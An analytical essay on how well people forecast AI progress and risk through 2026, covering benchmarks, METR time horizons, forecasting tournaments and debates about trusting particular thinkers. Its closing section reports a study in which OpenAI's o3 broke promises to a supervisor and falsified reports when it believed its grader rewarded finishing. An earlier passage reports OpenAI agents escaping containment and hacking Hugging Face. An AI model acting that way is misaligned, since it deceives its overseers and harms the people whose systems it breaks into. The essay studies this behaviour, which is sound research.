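| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
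| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic; Todd: $225 billion for the frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, although he had been more optimistic than most of the panel. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Someone who heard them say that a development was six months away, and expected it in six to eighteen months, would have forecast well.

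The gap between experts and superforecasters varied. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than experts and nine years earlier than the public.

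Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he could not tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10% to 20%, so a system that scores badly may be only a few doublings from scoring well.

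His comparison covers only five of his formal forecasts, three of which were within his stated range, and he chose how to present them. The claim that almost everyone underestimated progress also fits 2026 much better than 2025. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd forecast a lower score for a year later, even though many of them answered months before he did. The two surveys may have counted different scores, but a self-selected group of AI enthusiasts was probably closer to the truth than the panel.

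### Famous mathematics problems

Forecasters made their largest error about mathematics research. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* surveyed only people who had published at leading AI venues, so ignorance of the field does not explain their answer.

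Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He thought AI might be much better at difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, than at finding new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advance, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

LEAP's experts disagreed widely on a similar question in 2025. The most confident quarter gave about an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by 2040, and the least confident quarter gave about 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is roughly 10% a year for the first group and 2% for the second. A solution within about a year therefore favours the confident group's forecast by four or five to one. But it should have surprised that group too, unless they had expected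 most of the chance to come early.

### Cotra's forecast and the time-horizon measure

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for the year in Planned Obsolescence. She expected that by the end of December, the best AI system would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 24 hours (a 24-hour time horizon). Seven weeks later, she withdrew that forecast as much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

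To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the curve that its researchers fit to the results, which can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

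Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon follows from the same curve:

80% time horizon = *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

For example, if *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% time horizon is about 1.2 hours. Forecasts for the two levels can therefore differ tenfold even if the forecasters agree on how good a model is.

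A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. An AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot do a professional's daily work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals who were timed were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. Time horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but from very different levels.

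When Cotra made her forecast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. Recent progress looked somewhat faster, so she forecast 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. Then METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

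METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had error bars from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Its researchers calculate the error bars by resampling the tasks many times and refitting the curve each time, and with so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones each sample includes. When they left out the tasks that anyone could read online, the estimate fell to about 7 hours.

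The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. About 80% of professionals' attempts came within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of a task's true length, and where no professional had finished a task, METR's staff guessed its length. The longest times are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

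The shape of the curve can also make a model's time horizon fall when its record improves. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve no longer had to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply as tasks got longer. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried also lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models.

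The measurement alone did not refute Cotra's first forecast, but her other evidence made it reasonable to revise it. On the old trend, a model released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of roughly six and a half hours, which is inside the measurement's error bars. But Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. In other projects, agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take one person weeks or months, although both had unusually precise specifications.

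However, nobody can say how accurate either forecast was. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and both her old and new forecasts were longer than that.

Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 are easier to check. In each of five fields, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. By mid-August, she judged in Planned Obsolescence that AI had completed two of the five easier tasks, including finishing a Pokémon game, and probably a third, making a simple story game. It had arguably completed one of the five harder tasks, the one in mathematics research. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

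She estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI, and two AI models helped her with the scoring. The year before, she had made the opposite error, overestimating nearly every benchmark score except FrontierMath, but she still came third among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters.

### How accurate *AI 2027* has been

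Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, grade the scenario by comparing the pace of events with the pace it described. A score of 100% means events are on schedule. In February 2026, they gave it 65%. At that pace, something the scenario placed a year after publication would take about eighteen months.

That figure depended on how they combined their predictions. Averaging the 15 numerical predictions individually gave 75%, and the median was 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so they averaged within each subject first. They reported this result even though it was lower, which makes self-serving grading less of a worry.

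By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Faster progress explains only part of the rise, because the group had also dropped some of the older predictions about benchmarks and computing power. Revenue had exceeded the scenario's forecast. In *AI 2027* the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

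The scenario also correctly predicted that coding agents would take off in 2025 while general personal assistants struggled to find users. It was wrong about rivalry and politics. It predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the lead among American companies was two months at most. China had not merged its AI projects as predicted, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario described. The largest numerical error was about public attention, which polls showed growing much more slowly than predicted.

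In November the group, which by then had moved its own timelines much earlier, calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. Lifland and colleagues based this calculation on METR's rough estimate for one company, so it is much less certain than the revenue figures. If it is right, the scenario went from too fast to too slow within nine months on the quantity its authors care about most.

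*AI 2027* described the scenario its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace was therefore not a major forecasting failure. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track. It rates the prediction that openly available models would fade as clearly wrong, and the other four as still undecided.

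### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known predictions failed because AI did not change work as quickly as expected. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and counted four as misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of it. Geoffrey Hinton had advised in 2016 that people stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

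The Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI leaders are right. Its verdicts mix what AI can do with how much people use it. It graded Hinton's prediction by the number of radiologists, which could rise even if AI read scans better than they did. Altman's prediction is also hard to judge, because by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year, while agents in most other jobs were still rare.

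The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Whether a 48% success rate shows good judgement depends on how difficult the questions were, which these totals don't show.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. But AI spread faster than forecasters expected. Most thought workers would use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

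Nobody deserves much credit for forecasting normal economic growth in 2026. A sceptic who thinks AI will never transform the economy and a believer who expects it to do so in 2029 would both have predicted this, as would anyone who assumed that nothing would change.

### Which groups did best, and on how many tests

The people who expected the fastest progress in mathematics and coding were closest to the truth in 2026. *AI 2027* was among the closest, as were company leaders' forecasts after adding up to a year to their dates. AI experts on forecasting panels came next, followed by superforecasters and the public. The experts were only slightly more accurate than the superforecasters, and by spring they no longer led on time-horizon forecasts.

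AI researchers are too broad a group to rank as forecasters. Steinhardt noticed that experts who gave formal forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, did much better than those he asked in conversation. The researchers who answered 2054 were completing a long survey with no such reward, so their error is weak evidence about how well specialists do when they forecast carefully.

No group did well on everything. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Todd did not, but may have overestimated it. The enthusiasts who forecast the 2025 benchmarks well expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as the polls found. Company leaders predicted AI's capabilities well but were poor at predicting how soon it would change people's jobs.

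These results also amount to far fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. Todd's account of his errors also suggests that the forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons all depended heavily on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Someone who correctly guessed that it would continue could have beaten most experts on all three.

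There have been about four tests of AI forecasts in five years: the 2025 benchmarks, revenue, public attention, and Steinhardt's contest, which covered an earlier period with mostly different forecasters. Revenue is a partly separate test from the benchmarks, since the same people forecast the benchmarks well and revenue badly. Hardly anyone made forecasts for all four. The people with the best results for 2026 have one clear success on capabilities, in a year when almost any forecast of continued acceleration would have done well.

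## Whether accuracy about progress goes with accuracy about risk

Some people have forecast AI progress better than others, but nobody can yet check whether they also judge AI's risks better, because nobody knows how large those risks are. Researchers can, however, check whether good forecasters of progress are more or less worried than bad ones. The largest study to collect forecasts of both progress and risk from the same people is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

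### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament's four stages, which were designed to reward accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

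The Forecasting Research Institute can't reward anyone for accuracy about 2100, so it also asked participants to predict each other's answers. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. The institute was testing whether this skill might be an early sign of reliability about the distant future, but nobody has shown that it is. The test may also favour people with common opinions, who can do well by assuming that others think as they do.

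In this tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the figures for a catastrophe caused by AI as 12% and 2.13%. The two groups differed more about AI than about any other threat. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so part of the difference may be about how fragile they think civilisation is. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although the institute paid participants to persuade each other.

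### How far each group underestimated AI

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
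| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030.

The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. But all four depended on AI models improving faster than people expected, so together they are closer to a single result with a ratio of about 3.

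Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts may not have been the same people who forecast AI progress, but the results fit the idea that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own subjects, and that those who expected it in AI were right.

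Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, whereas the median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. Combining the participants' answers would therefore have improved short-term forecasts far more than working out which group to trust.

### Accuracy and worry

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

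This correlation doesn't measure whether people who are accurate about progress are also accurate about risk, because the institute knows only which risk estimates were high, not which were correct. Suppose that people who forecast progress well all give risk estimates near the truth, while those who forecast it badly guess too high as often as too low. Accuracy about progress would then go strongly with accuracy about risk, but its correlation with worry would still be zero.

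If accurate and inaccurate participants gave similar risk estimates, giving the accurate ones more weight would hardly change the average. Readers would therefore take much the same estimate from this tournament whether they think accuracy about progress carries over fully to risk or not at all.

The test was also a weak one. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, so luck probably had a large effect on the scores. Luck shrinks a correlation:

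observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If, for example, the true correlation between skill and worry were 0.3 and skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that a study of 169 people can distinguish from zero, so the institute could have missed a modest relationship in either direction.

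A more basic difficulty is that the Forecasting Research Institute found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 short-term questions between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Christiano pointed out to Yudkowsky that a forecast both sides share cannot favour either one, and this applies to much of the tournament.

The institute's correlations also combine all subjects. On the AI questions alone, the more worried group did better, which is some support for trusting its risk estimates. But the two groups differed in many other ways. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement already expected AI to advance quickly and be dangerous. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters,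 and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, that openness could explain both their better AI forecasts and their higher risk estimates, without any skill at judging danger.

Sarma and colleagues call knowing which kinds of forecaster best predict AI progress a "key input" for weighting longer-range forecasts. That is sensible for forecasts of what AI will be able to do in ten years, but the tournament gives little reason to apply the same weights to forecasts of whether AI will kill people. The next set of questions will be due in 2030, and one asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so it could separate the two groups much more sharply than the benchmarks did, though again only on progress.

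### Two months of argument

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues held their two-month debate between sceptics and worried experts partly to test this. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' from 25% to 20%. Five sceptics raised their estimates because of something they had learned or reconsidered, and four lowered theirs.

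Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Their forecasts were also much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a population collapse or very low human wellbeing. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried experts' was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go badly wrong, and whether anyone would survive.

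The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all due to be settled by 2030. For each of the most promising ones, participants then gave the probability that it would happen and their risk estimate if it did. An event counts as informative if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a good deal.

For each side, the most informative event by 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics would raise their median estimate to 1% if the tournament's superforecasters put the risk at 5% or more. The worried experts would lower theirs to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the same change among those researchers would not alter the median sceptic's estimate. Both sides were willing to defer, but mainly to people who shared their outlook, and a record of accurate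 AI forecasts would not necessarily change whom they deferred to.

### Which of the events have happened

The table shows the median answers for six of the events. For comparison, the worried experts' overall estimate was between 20% and 25% during the project, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (worried) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) | Late 2026 |
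|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or one of a few others as famous | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% | Happened |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% | Unclear |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% | Arguable |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | Not established |
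| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% | No sign of it |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% | Not happened |

AI met the mathematics condition in September 2026, when OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the worried experts had. If foreseeing AI's achievements makes people more credible on safety, this question favours the sceptics. Neither group expected the result to make them more worried. The median worried expert expected to put the risk at 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics expected their estimate to hardly change. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on this forecast, so small differences mean little. Aaronson's academics, however, had once named the same achievement as a reason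 to panic.

The question about disabling an AI is harder to settle. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking on the AI's own initiative and getting round its developers' restrictions, and OpenAI's agents did both when they escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its development work. Whether the pause counts as an attempt to disable the system depends on how strictly one reads the question. If it does, the result favours the worried experts by six to one, because they gave it a 30% chance and the sceptics gave it 5%. The sceptics may therefore have been worse at predicting how AI systems behave, despite doing better on mathematics. Even then, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise only from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

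The break-in is also relevant to the METR question, but doesn't meet its criteria. An evaluator would have to conclude that AI can do all three things in realistic conditions, and agents that can break into a company's systems may still be unable to keep themselves running when people try to stop them.

That question did more than any other to bring the two sides together on average, mostly because they would move closer if nothing alarming happened. One worried participant, under the alias Yael, put the risk at 22.9%, and a sceptic called Blake put it at 0.2%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap between them would grow from about 23 points to 30. If METR didn't find them by 2030, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19. Between them, they thought the finding about 22% likely, so they should expect the gap to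 shrink by about one point, or roughly 5%.

The five alignment researchers in the table are Christiano, Nanda, Ngo, Shah and Nate Soares. Christiano and Nanda gave public warnings in autumn 2026, and there is no sign that their estimates have halved.

### Garfinkel's case against special deference to Yudkowsky

Studies of groups can't show how much to trust a particular person, and people most often ask that about Yudkowsky. By 2022 he was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky's view deserves no more weight than the view of any other clever person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel still says that the danger from AI may deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival.

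Garfinkel's clearest examples are early ones. Yudkowsky guessed that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Two years later, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team started a new programming language for this, Flare, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel thinks this work contributed little to AI.

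These forecasts predicted far faster progress than occurred, and anyone who trusts Yudkowsky because he saw AI coming should count them along with his successes. He also expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction by default, but the technology never arrived, so his forecast of its danger was never tested. He was once very confident about an approaching catastrophe and wrong about its date, which is a reason to discount his confidence today, but not evidence that he misjudges how dangerous a technology is once it exists.

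Two of Garfinkel's other examples directly concern Yudkowsky's reasoning about danger. Yudkowsky recalls that by the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had important gaps and didn't justify such a high figure. Most of them assumed a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, which many researchers later doubted.

The other example is Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments. These start from a theorem that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways can be described as maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. In a 2016 introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky made this central to his explanation of why advanced AI would single-mindedly pursue goals. Shah objected that almost any behaviour, even that of a machine that only twitches, maximises *some* utility function, so the theorem alone doesn't imply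 that AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. Garfinkel found the objection convincing.

If these criticisms are right, they are better evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement of risk than any forecast of progress, because they concern the arguments his risk estimate depends on. But no event has settled whether they are right, as the arrival of 2010 settled the nanotechnology forecast. Readers have to assess the arguments themselves to know whether Yudkowsky misjudged them, and if they can do that, they have less need of his record.

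Ngo replied to Garfinkel that a mixed record is normal for someone with original ideas, and this fits most of these examples. A reader who ignored Yudkowsky in 2001 because of Flare would have missed his early insight that advanced AI would matter a great deal. But Ngo's reply is a much weaker reason to adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty, since most of Garfinkel's examples are worthwhile ideas that Yudkowsky held too confidently.

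### Who won the debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky and Garfinkel draw opposite conclusions from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team having a few deep insights and writing an AI able to improve its own code. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement". When Hanson pressed him on how big the jump would be, he suggested that economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson thought progress would depend more on computing power and accumulated "content", which is close to what people now call data.

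Garfinkel thinks the following decade favoured Hanson. Companies that now spend many billions of dollars have improved AI by using enormous amounts of computing power and data, and nobody has done it in a basement. He also thinks that Yudkowsky gave weak reasons for such an extreme forecast. One was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and another was that a fairly small change in brain design separates people from chimpanzees.

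Yudkowsky's reading relies on other parts of the debate. In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within three days it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this showed that a simple general method could quickly overtake a large store of human knowledge. Hanson had also thought that computer copies of human brains would probably arrive before AI of human ability, and AI has since advanced much further than brain copying.

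Hanson was closer on what AI would cost to build and how many people it would take, while Yudkowsky was closer on how far general learning methods would go and how soon AI would matter. Who someone thinks won the debate therefore depends largely on which of these questions they think it was about, and people who already agree with one side can easily choose the questions on which that side did better.

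Neither reading settles whether AI will improve itself so fast that nobody has time to respond, which is the claim that matters most for risk. Garfinkel thought in 2022 that this forecast would very probably fail, and the version in which a small team succeeds with little computing power already has. But METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic makes rapid self-improvement more plausible than it looked then, though in a form that requires the huge data centres Hanson would have expected.

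### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano did make one set of forecasts that can be clearly checked. After their 2021 discussion, they compared their estimates of the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The likelihood ratio is 16/8, or 2. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better understanding of AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a credence of 67%. Four more independent results of the same strength would raise that to 97%. Yudkowsky said "at least" 16%, so his actual estimate may have been higher, but only the figure he gave can count in his favour. He also thought the result would probably not happen. A forecaster who had given it 60% would have beaten him by almost four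 to one, a bigger margin than his over Christiano.

Christiano's 8% was close to the 8.6% that the tournament's experts gave, and more than three times the superforecasters' 2.3%. So the result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano, but it favours Christiano over the superforecasters more strongly.

The result is also weaker evidence on the two men's main disagreement, which was over how suddenly AI would advance. Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps than Christiano did. But Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard in 2024, one point short of gold, so the final step was small. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not clearly more abrupt.

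As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a listener would put the chance of catastrophe at 90% if they trusted Yudkowsky's judgement and 20% if they trusted Christiano's. If they trust both equally at first, their estimate is 55%. The Olympiad result raises it to 67% with full carry-over and 61% with half carry-over. Most of the listener's worry was there before the Olympiad and came from what each man said about danger.

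The gap between the two has since narrowed. Christiano, whose Olympiad forecast was worse, now also warns of a high risk of an AI takeover. His worry is partly about how companies train their models, and he could be right about that no matter who made the better forecast about mathematics.

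## Whether current AI systems behave as the safety arguments predicted

Christiano thinks that training teaches models to game their grading, and researchers can already test part of this worry because today's models have gone through that kind of training. The results bear on safety more directly than the speed of progress does. A model's mathematical proof is hardly evidence of what it is trying to achieve, while its behavior when following an instruction would prevent a high score is much better evidence. This evidence also comes from the systems themselves, so nobody has to estimate how well someone who is good at forecasting progress can forecast danger.

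The main limitation of this evidence is that researchers can study only existing systems, whereas the safety arguments are about systems able to take control from people.

### What each side expected

People who make safety arguments have long predicted that a system will pursue whatever earned it reward in training, even where that differs from what its designers wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. People who make safety arguments also predicted that a capable system would behave differently when it thought someone was watching, because people correct the bad behaviour they see.

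Critics expected much of the problem to be solved as AI systems got better at understanding people. Steven Pinker argued that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would not disastrously misread its instructions. Chatbots strengthened this argument, because a model trained on vast amounts of human writing learns what people usually mean and object to. On this view, such models should mostly do what people intend, and their failures should look like misunderstandings that become rarer as the models improve.

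The critics were largely right that AI systems would understand what people meant. But Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case for AI risk widely known, had not assumed otherwise. He imagined a machine whose goal was to make people happy, and that did so by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. He accepted that the machine might know its programmers had meant something else, but it would still use the electrodes because its goal was to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

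A model that understands people well therefore fits both views. The two sides disagree about whether a model that knows what people want will do something else to get a higher score.

### How the arguments have changed since 2014

Bostrom pictured a different kind of system from today's. He worried most about one project getting so far ahead that its machine could shape the future alone. In his scenario, programmers would give the machine a goal, and it would pursue that goal in ways they never intended. In 2026 several companies are within months of each other, and nobody writes a goal into a language model. Developers train it to predict text and then reward it for answers and actions that score well, and any aims it has come from that training.

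Safety researchers have adapted their arguments to this. Many now distinguish between a reward that fails to measure what developers want and a model that learns a different goal, one that happened to coincide with the reward during training, as the coin program did. Many also expect a more gradual transition than Bostrom described, with weaker systems causing smaller accidents first.

Some critics see these changes as evidence against the whole case. They say that if the original arguments had been sound, people would have refined them instead of introducing new ones. A gradual transition also weakens Bostrom's main reason for solving the problem in advance, which was that humanity might get only one attempt. Defenders reply that finding a new problem doesn't solve an old one, and that Bostrom's claim that power is useful for almost any goal never depended on one project suddenly getting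 far ahead.

The defenders are right about that claim, but the suspicion is reasonable, because people who keep a conclusion while replacing the reasons for it may have been more attached to the conclusion than to the reasons. One safeguard is to give credit only for predictions that people made before the evidence was available. The prediction about reward meets that standard, because Carlsmith used the same reasoning to support his third premise in 2021. The prediction about being watched does too, because Bostrom warned that a machine might cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong. But his scenario of a single project far ahead of the rest has matched events poorly so far.

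### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

The strongest test of the prediction about reward comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In training, an automated grader scores what a model does. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims for a high score acts just like one that aims to do what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues distinguished between these aims by changing what models believed about the grader.

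Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so neither copy could imitate an example from them. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

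Højmark and colleagues ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

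The early version's odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, while the late version's odds rose by a factor of about 68. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

The late version might just have been better at absorbing documents. To check this, the researchers also invented preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested which preference the model followed when two sources conflicted. The sources were the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. Across four versions of o3 and 14 tests, the grader's influence grew on average, while the balance between the other three changed much less, so the growth was specific to the grader.

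The evidence for growth was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. In a separate set of tests, the early and late versions acted to please the grader at similar rates, around 40%. The tasks were mostly short and simple, and all the evidence of growth comes from one training run.

Someone who expected reward to shape a model's aims might have given this result a 70% chance. A critic who knew that the model had received no safety training might have given it 30%. These rough guesses give a likelihood ratio of a little over 2 in favour of the safety arguments. The ratio is modest because critics make their prediction about finished products, which companies also train to be honest and helpful.

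The results also give the critics some support. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did, so a company that always rewarded honesty might get a very honest model. However, that honesty would depend on the model still believing that a competent grader was checking, and people most need a model to be honest where nobody can check.

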